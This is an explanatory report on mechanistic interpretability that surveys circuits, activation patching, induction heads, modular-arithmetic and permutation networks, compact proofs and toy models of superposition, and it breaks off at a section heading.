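# Mechanistic interpretability as a research programme: from circuits in small networks to features in large models

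## What mechanistic interpretability tries to explain, and in what units

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by identifying the parts of the network that produce them and showing how those parts interact. Engineers write the training procedure but not the computation the network learns. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

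*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), sets two conditions for a mechanistic analysis. It must examine the network's internals, and it must support claims about cause and effect, which usually requires the researcher to change something inside the network and measure what happens. A benchmark score fails the first condition. So does a heat map of the pixels that most influenced an image classifier, because it shows which inputs mattered but not what the network did with them.

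### One pass through a transformer

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input. The weights are like a computer program's code, and the activations are like the values of its variables during one run.

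Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer. It takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Take the input "The Colosseum is in". The model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. This vector has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

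$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The final vector is the embedding plus the sum of what every layer added. This makes the architecture unusually easy to decompose, because a researcher can ask how much each term contributed directly to the answer.

The term $\mathrm{Attn}$ stands for a set of attention heads that work in parallel. Heads are the only parts that move information between token positions. To update a position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that this involves two separable operations. One pair of weight matrices determines which positions the head draws on, and another pair determines what it copies from them and in what form.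 In the example, a head updating the position of "in" could bring over information from "Colosseum".

The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position by itself:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector into a longer list, typically four times as long, whose entries are called neurons. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each neuron separately, in the simplest version by setting negative numbers to zero, and $W_2$ brings the result back to the original length. Because $\sigma$ acts on the neurons separately, they are more than an arbitrary choice of coordinates, and a single neuron might mean something. If the residual stream is rotated, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model behaves exactly as before, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean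 anything.

At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the last vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. A transformer with no layers would go straight from embedding to unembedding, so it could learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Anything beyond that has to come from the heads and the MLP blocks.

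### Features, circuits and the claims of "Zoom In"

Heads, neurons and matrices are the units in which engineers build a network. They need not be the units in which its computation makes sense to a human reader. The essay that set the terms for this question came from OpenAI: Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, reported on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, mainly in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They put forward three claims and called them speculative:

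- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, and often to single neurons.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study and understand as rigorously as the features.
- Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, a property they called universality.

The list was modelled on the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which held up and one of which was badly wrong.

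In the essay's glossary, a feature is a scalar function of the input, for example a number that rises when an image contains a curve at a certain angle. Barez and colleagues count a structure as a feature only if it predicts the presence of a concept and also affects the network's behaviour. In this report, "feature" means a property of the input that a network represents internally, whatever method is used to find it. The meaning of "circuit" has broadened. In 2020 a circuit's nodes were features and its edges were the weights between them, but researchers now also draw circuits whose nodes are attention heads or entire MLP blocks. In all these uses, a circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour.

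The evidence for the claims was uneven. It was strongest for a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that fire for curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron covering one orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Images optimised to make them fire contain curves, as do the photographs that excite them most. The neurons fire for artificial curves at the expected angle and hardly at all for straight lines. When a photograph rotates, one neuron stops firing and its neighbour starts. The incoming weights have the shape of the curve, the neurons in the next layer that build on the curve detectors detect things like circles and spirals, and a version of the detectors with all weights set by hand behaves much like the original. Few later claims about single features rest on so many independent checks. The team had seen only a couple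 of similar low-level features across several image networks, and called this evidence for universality anecdotal.

### Why neurons looked like poor units

The same essay contained the finding that turned much of the field away from neurons. One neuron in InceptionV1, numbered 4e:55, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons that fire for several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic. They are hard to analyse partly because their meanings multiply across connections. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider one at a time.

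Olah and colleagues also found a neuron elsewhere in the network that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers called this superposition and hypothesized that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

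Neurons in language models looked no easier to interpret. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activations for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 percent. This figure depends on the explanation method as well as the neurons, because a neuron with a precise role that takes a paragraph to describe would count as a failure. The essay also distinguishes polysemanticity, an observation about neurons, from superposition, one proposed cause of it.

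### Ablation and activation patching

Knowing what makes a part fire does not settle whether the network uses it. For that, researchers interfere with the part and watch the output. Let $M$ be a score for the behaviour in question and $S$ a set of parts. For the input $x$ = "The Colosseum is in", a common score is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The effect of $S$ is the score on the normal run minus the score after $S$ is replaced:

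$$s(S,x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $\tilde h_S$ stands for the replacement activations and the rest of the network runs as usual. Suppose the score is 5 on the normal run and drops to 1 when a researcher replaces the output of one MLP block. The effect of that block is 4. A negative effect would mean that the block had been working against the right answer.

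The effect of an intervention depends on what replaces the original activations. Ablation removes a part's contribution by setting its activations to zero or to their average over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly better justified, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. Both versions are imprecise because they can damage all the information in the activations at once. On the Colosseum prompt, this includes the information that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum.

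Activation patching locates the parts of a model that respond to a difference between two prompts. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with its saved value, and checks how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the choice of landmark matters. Replacing the Louvre sentence with an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate the parts that track the language. The method does not detect parts that handle what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a place.

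The direction of the patch also matters. Copying activations from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether a part is necessary, by showing whether the behaviour breaks without its normal activations. Copying activations from a normal run into an altered one tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. In a run on random words, restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head alone does nothing because "Peace" is still missing.

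*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, takes an unchanged output after such a patch to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. This common shorthand fails in the Nobel circuit, where patching the head would leave the output unchanged although half of the relevant information passes through it. Redundancy can also hide a part's contribution. Some models contain backup heads that do little until another head is disrupted and then take over part of its work. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70 percent of the loss, so a plain ablation would have shown less than a third of the original part's contribution.

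*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) examines how much such choices matter in real models. Zhang and Nanda looked for the MLP blocks that GPT-2 XL uses to recall facts by restoring activations in runs on corrupted prompts. When they corrupted the subject of the sentence by adding random noise to its embedding, as an influential earlier study had done, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped in another subject instead, the peak largely vanished. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapping. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend swapping. An effect size therefore means little unless we know which prompts, replacement and score were used to measure it.

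### From small networks to large models and back to neurons

The questions behind mechanistic interpretability predate its name. Barez and colleagues trace them to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on concepts distributed over many units, and to researchers who extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks in the 1990s. In 2015, other researchers found neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers in language processing trained many small classifiers, called probes, to test whether a layer's activations contained information such as a word's grammatical category. However, a network may never use the information a probe can read out, which is a large part of why the later programme emphasized intervention so heavily.

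After the work on InceptionV1, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, partly because they had made much less progress on MLPs. Other groups worked out how toy networks do modular addition and traced single behaviours in GPT-2. By mid-2024, researchers had extracted millions of learned features from large language models using sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. In 2026, part of the field went back to neurons and weights. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the polysemantic neurons he had helped to make famous.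 In a companion study from his company Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and reactions to it were split. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's inner workings.

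Hilton's figure bears on a disagreement throughout the programme between researchers who want a complete account of something small and those who would settle for a partial account of something large. Olah and colleagues recognised early on that a claim about a small circuit is falsifiable, since anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights, but that it covers very little of what the model does. They hoped that, with enough effort, statements about a model's behaviour could be broken down into statements about circuits. Researchers who doubt this, or don't want to wait for it, point out that one can steer or monitor a large model without understanding all of it. But a partial account may leave out the rare case that someone most needs to know about. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance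 in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

The two sides also tend to offer different kinds of evidence, and a result that one side counts as a success can look like a failure to the other. The following sections are therefore arranged by kind of evidence, starting with the small networks that researchers have come closest to explaining completely.

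## Complete algorithms read out of small trained networks

Some networks are small enough that researchers can try to explain everything they do, and a few are small enough to run on every possible input. Most of the networks studied this way learn a task with known mathematical structure, such as adding numbers on a clock face, but the most influential result came from small language models.

### Induction heads

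Without MLP blocks, the small transformers that Elhage and colleagues studied have only one nonlinear part apart from the rescaling step, namely the attention weights. One can therefore multiply out the rest of each head into two large tables:

$$C_{QK} = W_E^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K W_E, \qquad C_{OV} = W_U W_O W_V W_E.$$

Here $W_E$ and $W_U$ are the embedding and unembedding matrices, and the other four matrices belong to the head. Each table has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table (for "query" and "key") contains the scores that determine how much the head at a given token attends to each earlier token. The OV table (for "output" and "value") contains the change in every logit that results from attending to a token.

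A one-layer model consists entirely of these tables and the direct path from embedding to unembedding. It amounts to a very long list of patterns like "keep … in mind", where an earlier word and the current word together make some next word more likely. Splitting each pattern across two tables causes odd errors. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one OV table has some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of such a model to what one gets from looking at the weights of a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but far too large to hold in one's head.

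Two layers allow something closer to a program. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later reaches A again.

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" copies information from each position to the next. The residual stream at B now contains the information that A came before it.
2. In the second layer, an "induction head" compares a query computed from the current token, A, with a key computed from each earlier position. The keys depend on what the previous-token head wrote, so the best match is the position that came right after A, which is B.
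3. The induction head's OV matrices copy B, and the logit of B rises.

A single layer cannot do this, because a head's score for a pair of positions would depend only on the tokens at those positions and not on their neighbours.

If the account is right, induction heads should work even on meaningless text, and they did work on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. The weight matrices that match or copy tokens should also have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive. All the induction heads scored near the positive extreme for both QK and OV. Elhage and colleagues had selected these heads for their strong connection to the previous-token head, so they considered whether the check was circular. They concluded that it wasn't, because a strong connection need not be positive. They also conceded that positive eigenvalues don't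 prove copying, because one can construct exceptions.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how much of a language model's in-context learning induction heads explain. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss (the penalty for poor predictions) between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed during the same period, while one-layer models showed neither the jump nor the heads.

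Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because of a common cause, so the team tested the link by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at every position with the key at the position before it, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Ablation gave the most direct evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning, and in small attention-only models they appeared to account for almost all of it.

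The evidence is weaker for larger models. For small models with MLP blocks, Olsson and colleagues considered the ablations only suggestive that induction heads are the main mechanism. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, partly because the computation needed for a full set grows faster than the model. They relied instead on the coincidence in training time and some striking examples from a model with 13 billion parameters, such as a head that copies random sequences and also links words to their translations in English, French and German. Because analysing weights was too complicated in large models with MLP blocks, the team changed the definition of an induction head to one based on its behaviour on repeated random tokens. Calling a head in a large model an induction head therefore establishes only that it behaves this way, and the two-head mechanism behind the behaviour is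 inferred from small models.

### Addition modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP block of 512 neurons. They trained it to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Networks like this show a behaviour called grokking, in which they fit the training pairs early, fail on the other pairs for thousands of passes through the data, and then rather suddenly get those right as well.

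The algorithm Nanda and colleagues found places the numbers around a circle, so that adding them becomes a matter of adding angles. For a modulus $p$ and a whole number $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/p$. The embedding turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$. The attention heads and neurons combine these according to the identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
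$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

The output weights then give each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc,$$

which is highest when $c$ equals $a+b$ up to a multiple of $p$.

For $p=7$, $k=1$, $a=3$ and $b=5$, the cosines of the two input angles are about −0.90 and −0.22, and the sines are about 0.43 and −0.97. The identities give 0.62 for the cosine of the summed angle and 0.78 for its sine, which are the coordinates of the point on the circle for the number 1. The correct answer, $c=1$, scores 1. Its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.62, 3 and 6 score −0.22, and 4 and 5 score −0.90.

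With $p=113$ and $k=1$, the neighbours of the correct answer score about 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. Using a different $k$ only changes which candidates are the close rivals. For $k=14$, they are the candidates eight places from the correct answer, since $14 \times 8$ is one short of 113. But if several frequencies contribute, a candidate has to score well at all of them. The network Nanda and colleagues analysed used $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$. With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5, the candidates eight places away score about 1.4, and the immediate neighbours score about −2.

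The weights support this account. The matrix that maps the neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder has less than 0.55 percent of the matrix's norm. The researchers projected the neurons' activations onto those directions and found that the sums given by the trigonometric identities explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 follow a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

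The researchers then replaced the 433 neurons with the polynomials, which raised the loss by only 3 percent. Keeping only the logit components at the five key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the other components were mostly noise. When the researchers instead removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

Nanda and colleagues then used the key frequencies to re-examine the training run. They measured how well the unfinished network did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. The network memorised the training pairs until about epoch 1,400. It then built the trigonometric circuit until about epoch 9,400, though its score on unseen pairs barely changed. That score improved suddenly only afterwards, as weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorised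 answers. The seemingly sudden capability had thus been forming for thousands of epochs. However, the measures require the frequencies of the finished network, and the team could not predict when the sudden improvement would come.

### The Clock and the Pizza

This account was about as complete as any in the field, but Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that many networks trained on modular addition don't simply learn this algorithm. They named the trigonometric algorithm the Clock. When they fixed the attention weights to be constant, a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 59 learned a different method, which they called the Pizza.

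Both begin with numbers on a circle. The Clock multiplies sines and cosines, while the Pizza takes the average of the two input points:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

This average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose angle is half the sum. To double the angle, the network can use the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$, which needs only absolute values. Those are easy to build from ReLU neurons, the kind that set negative inputs to zero. The score for candidate $c$ becomes

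$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor lowers the correct answer's score more for some sums than for others. In the example with $p=7$, the correct answer to 3 + 5 scores 0.62 instead of 1. The sum 2 + 6 also leaves remainder 1, but 2 and 6 lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, so their average is close to the centre and the correct answer scores only 0.22. Networks make up for this by running several copies of the Pizza algorithm at different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the embedding, accuracy was 32.8 percent, and with three circles it was 91.4 percent.

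The extra factor also distinguishes the two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to its variation over all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for a Clock network with ordinary attention. When they varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

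How well a formula fits the logits is a poor guide to which algorithm a network uses. On the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance, but the Clock formula, which is wrong for that network, still explained about 75 percent. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows this more cleanly with synthetic data, where the basis functions for either algorithm explain 81 percent of the variance in logits generated by the other. Someone who had thought of only one algorithm could easily take such a number as confirmation.

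The famous result describes only a minority of the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, even though the task was always the same. Circular embeddings appeared in 34 percent of the one-layer models and in 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The others fit neither account. They arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left their algorithms for later work.

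Several researchers have since looked for what the different solutions have in common. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the trigonometric algorithm in a recurrent network and uses interventions on the weights to show that the frequencies matter. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) traces the difference between Clock and Pizza to the attention layer's output, which is a point at the summed angle in Clock and a plain vector sum in Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm behind the variants, although earlier studies had found that simple MLP networks use every available frequency and transformers use only a few.

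According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), work from 2025 treats all known addition algorithms as instances of an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from several of its remainders. In the example with 113, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the correct one does well in every set. This may well be the right level of detail for a general statement about modular addition, but it leaves out how a given network carries out each step, which one would need to know to predict the effect of changing a particular neuron.

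*The Discrete-Log Clock* deals with multiplication, for which an earlier study had found all frequencies in use and no clear pattern. Replacing each nonzero number with its discrete logarithm turns multiplication modulo a prime into addition, so a network can have a simple circular structure that is visible only after the inputs are relabeled.

### Two explanations of one permutation network

The Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms learned by different networks. For permutations, two teams studied the same kind of network on the same task and disagreed about what it was doing. The network receives two permutations of five objects and must output the permutation that results from applying one after the other. The 120 permutations of five objects form the group $S_5$. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) explains that the task amounts to completing a multiplication table, since the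 test pairs are new combinations of permutations that already appeared in training.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda generalised the Clock in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). One can represent each permutation $a$ by a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that combining permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by the trace of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c = ab$.

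Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are the numbers 1 and −1. They noticed instead that a neuron's inputs take only a few distinct values, each shared by a set of permutations called a coset. A typical neuron receives zero input exactly when the combined permutation sends, say, object 1 to place 5. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations. They judged that most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted cosets equally well, and they could not replicate the rest.

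They tested the coset account by intervening on 128 networks. Swapping the embeddings of the two inputs cut accuracy to 1 percent. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy to zero, but flipping both signs did no harm. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value even lowered the loss. They had predicted all of these results, and the matrix account gave no reason to expect the last one.

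Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then repeated these interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the results were weak evidence for it.

Wu and colleagues argue that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but that neither had worked out how the neurons combine. In their account, each circuit uses a small set of vectors that the matrices $\rho$ permute. The simplest case for $S_5$ is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The inputs to a neuron built on such vectors are combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every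 pair of vectors, 25 in this case. This explains why networks in the older data learn one four-dimensional representation of $S_5$ much more often than another of the same size. The rarer one needs at least ten vectors and so 100 neurons.

### Proofs as a test of explanations

Wu and colleagues also had a stricter way to compare the accounts, taken from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input. An explanation is better if it makes the proof shorter and the guaranteed accuracy higher. The proof must assume that the unexplained parts of the network take the worst possible values, whereas an ablation would set them to their average.

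Gross and colleagues used explanations of how networks work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. They studied 151 small attention-only transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Checking all 16.8 million inputs takes around 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the true accuracy of 99.9 percent. A proof that uses only the division of the network into separate paths and the fact that the order of the inputs hardly matters takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95 percent. Using the rest of the explanation reduces the computation to about 2 million operations, but lowers the guarantee to around 70 percent.

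The lost 30 points come from small deviations that the explanation treats as noise. Each is harmless in practice, but the proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the worst way. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices in a row, the guarantee became useless even though the actual error was small. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. That would be a serious obstacle in networks with many layers, and theirs had only one, with no MLP block.

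Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the permutation group $S_5$ and used both the coset account and their own to prove lower bounds on each network's accuracy. The coset account gave a bound of 0 percent for every network. Their own account gave a bound of at least 95 percent for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of these departed from the account, for instance by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams reported, so those properties did not distinguish the networks that fit the new account from those that did not.

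*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations of any kind, because they reward explanations that are both accurate and simple. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of zero may only mean that someone translated a decent explanation into a clumsy proof. Wu and colleagues give the same caveat about their treatment of the coset account, which they still regard as partly right.

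### From small networks to large ones

In the best of these cases, researchers can show that an explanation is sufficient for the entire network, either by replacing the network's parts with the formulas or by giving a proof that covers every input. Stander and colleagues acknowledge that this was possible because they had access to every input, a mathematical theory of the task much older than neural networks, and a model with one hidden layer. Even so, they found it hard to be confident in their conclusions, and the next paper refuted part of their account.

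Researchers have none of these advantages with a large language model, and the fact that an explanation is sufficient for a small network is no evidence that a large one works the same way. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that MLP blocks hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so explanations based only on attention heads could cover less than a third of the model.

Parts of the small-network results also appear in larger models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that the language model Llama-3.1-8B represents numbers on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The model uses the same decimal addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August, rather than the circle of twelve that the small networks might lead one to expect for months.

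## Toy models built to test the theory of superposition

Polysemantic neurons were a major obstacle to extending explanations of small networks from attention heads to MLP blocks. If superposition causes polysemanticity, researchers should study overlapping directions in activation space rather than individual neurons.

The hypothesis builds on another one, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each feature:

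$$h(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i.$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the input and $w_i$ is its direction. The features can be complicated functions of the input, and only the step from features to activations has to be linear. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that this linear format is the natural one for a neural network, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. The formula allows more feature directions than there are dimensions.

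Researchers don't know the true features of a language model, so they can't directly test the superposition hypothesis there. Elhage and colleagues instead trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

### Storing more features than dimensions

Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, and each number stands for one feature. It is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to rebuild it:

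$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b), \qquad L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the model uses the same matrix to recover the feature. The weight $I_i$ in the loss is the feature's importance.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the others, because storing an extra feature adds at least as much error through interference as it removes. With the ReLU, if feature $i$ alone is active at full strength, the error it causes in the readout of feature $j$ is proportional to $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2$. Negative overlaps then cause no error, and a slightly negative bias removes the error from small positive overlaps.

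*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features that are either 0 or 1 share a single dimension. The features point in opposite directions, so $h = x_1 - x_2$. $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers the second, unless both are active, in which case they cancel and both are read as 0. If each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, the expected error is $2p^2$. Storing only one feature and reading the other as 0 gives an expected error of $p$, so sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half. A purely linear readout would recover only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

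Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of sparsity and relative importance in this two-feature problem. Some networks did not represent the second feature, some used the whole dimension for it, and some represented both features in that dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, as in a phase change, and they lie where the loss curves of two arrangements cross. With 20 features and five dimensions, networks trained on dense inputs represented only the five most important features. As sparsity rose, the less important features began to share dimensions first and the most important ones last.

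### Five features in two dimensions

A toy network with five features and two dimensions stores only the two most important features when inputs are dense, placing them at right angles. At 80 percent sparsity it stores four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90 percent it stores all five, as a pentagon.

Five features can be represented by vectors of length 1, each 72 degrees from the next, with a bias of −0.31 on each readout. The overlap between neighbours is cos 72° = 0.31, and the overlap between the others is cos 144° = −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its readout is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The readouts for its neighbours, features 2 and 5, are 0.31 − 0.31 = 0. Those for features 3 and 4 are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero.

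When features 1 and 3 are active together, each lowers the other's readout by 0.81. Since 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 is negative, both are read out as zero. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each. Subtracting 0.31 from that total leaves a readout of 0.31, although feature 2 is absent from the input.

| Active in the input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
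| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trained networks make up for the drop from 1 to 0.69 by lengthening the vectors. With vectors of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, the network outputs 1 for a single feature at full strength, but the false signal for feature 2 also grows, to 0.45.

The scheme works only because such collisions are rare. If each feature is active on 5 percent of inputs, as in one of the pentagon experiments, about 20 percent of inputs contain exactly one active feature and 2 percent contain two or more. If each feature were active on half of inputs, 81 percent would contain two or more.

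The arrangement of features also depends on which ones occur together. Neighbours on the pentagon do no harm when both are active, because each adds back what the bias subtracts from the other. When Elhage and colleagues made some features always occur together, the networks placed them at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. The networks placed features that never occurred together in opposite directions.

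To study larger networks, the team measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. For the pentagon, this is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or two-fifths. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8. They belong to tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs, pentagons and square antiprisms (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees). Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electric charges that repel one another will settle on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was at least partly a quirk of their model.

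### Why there is room for so many directions

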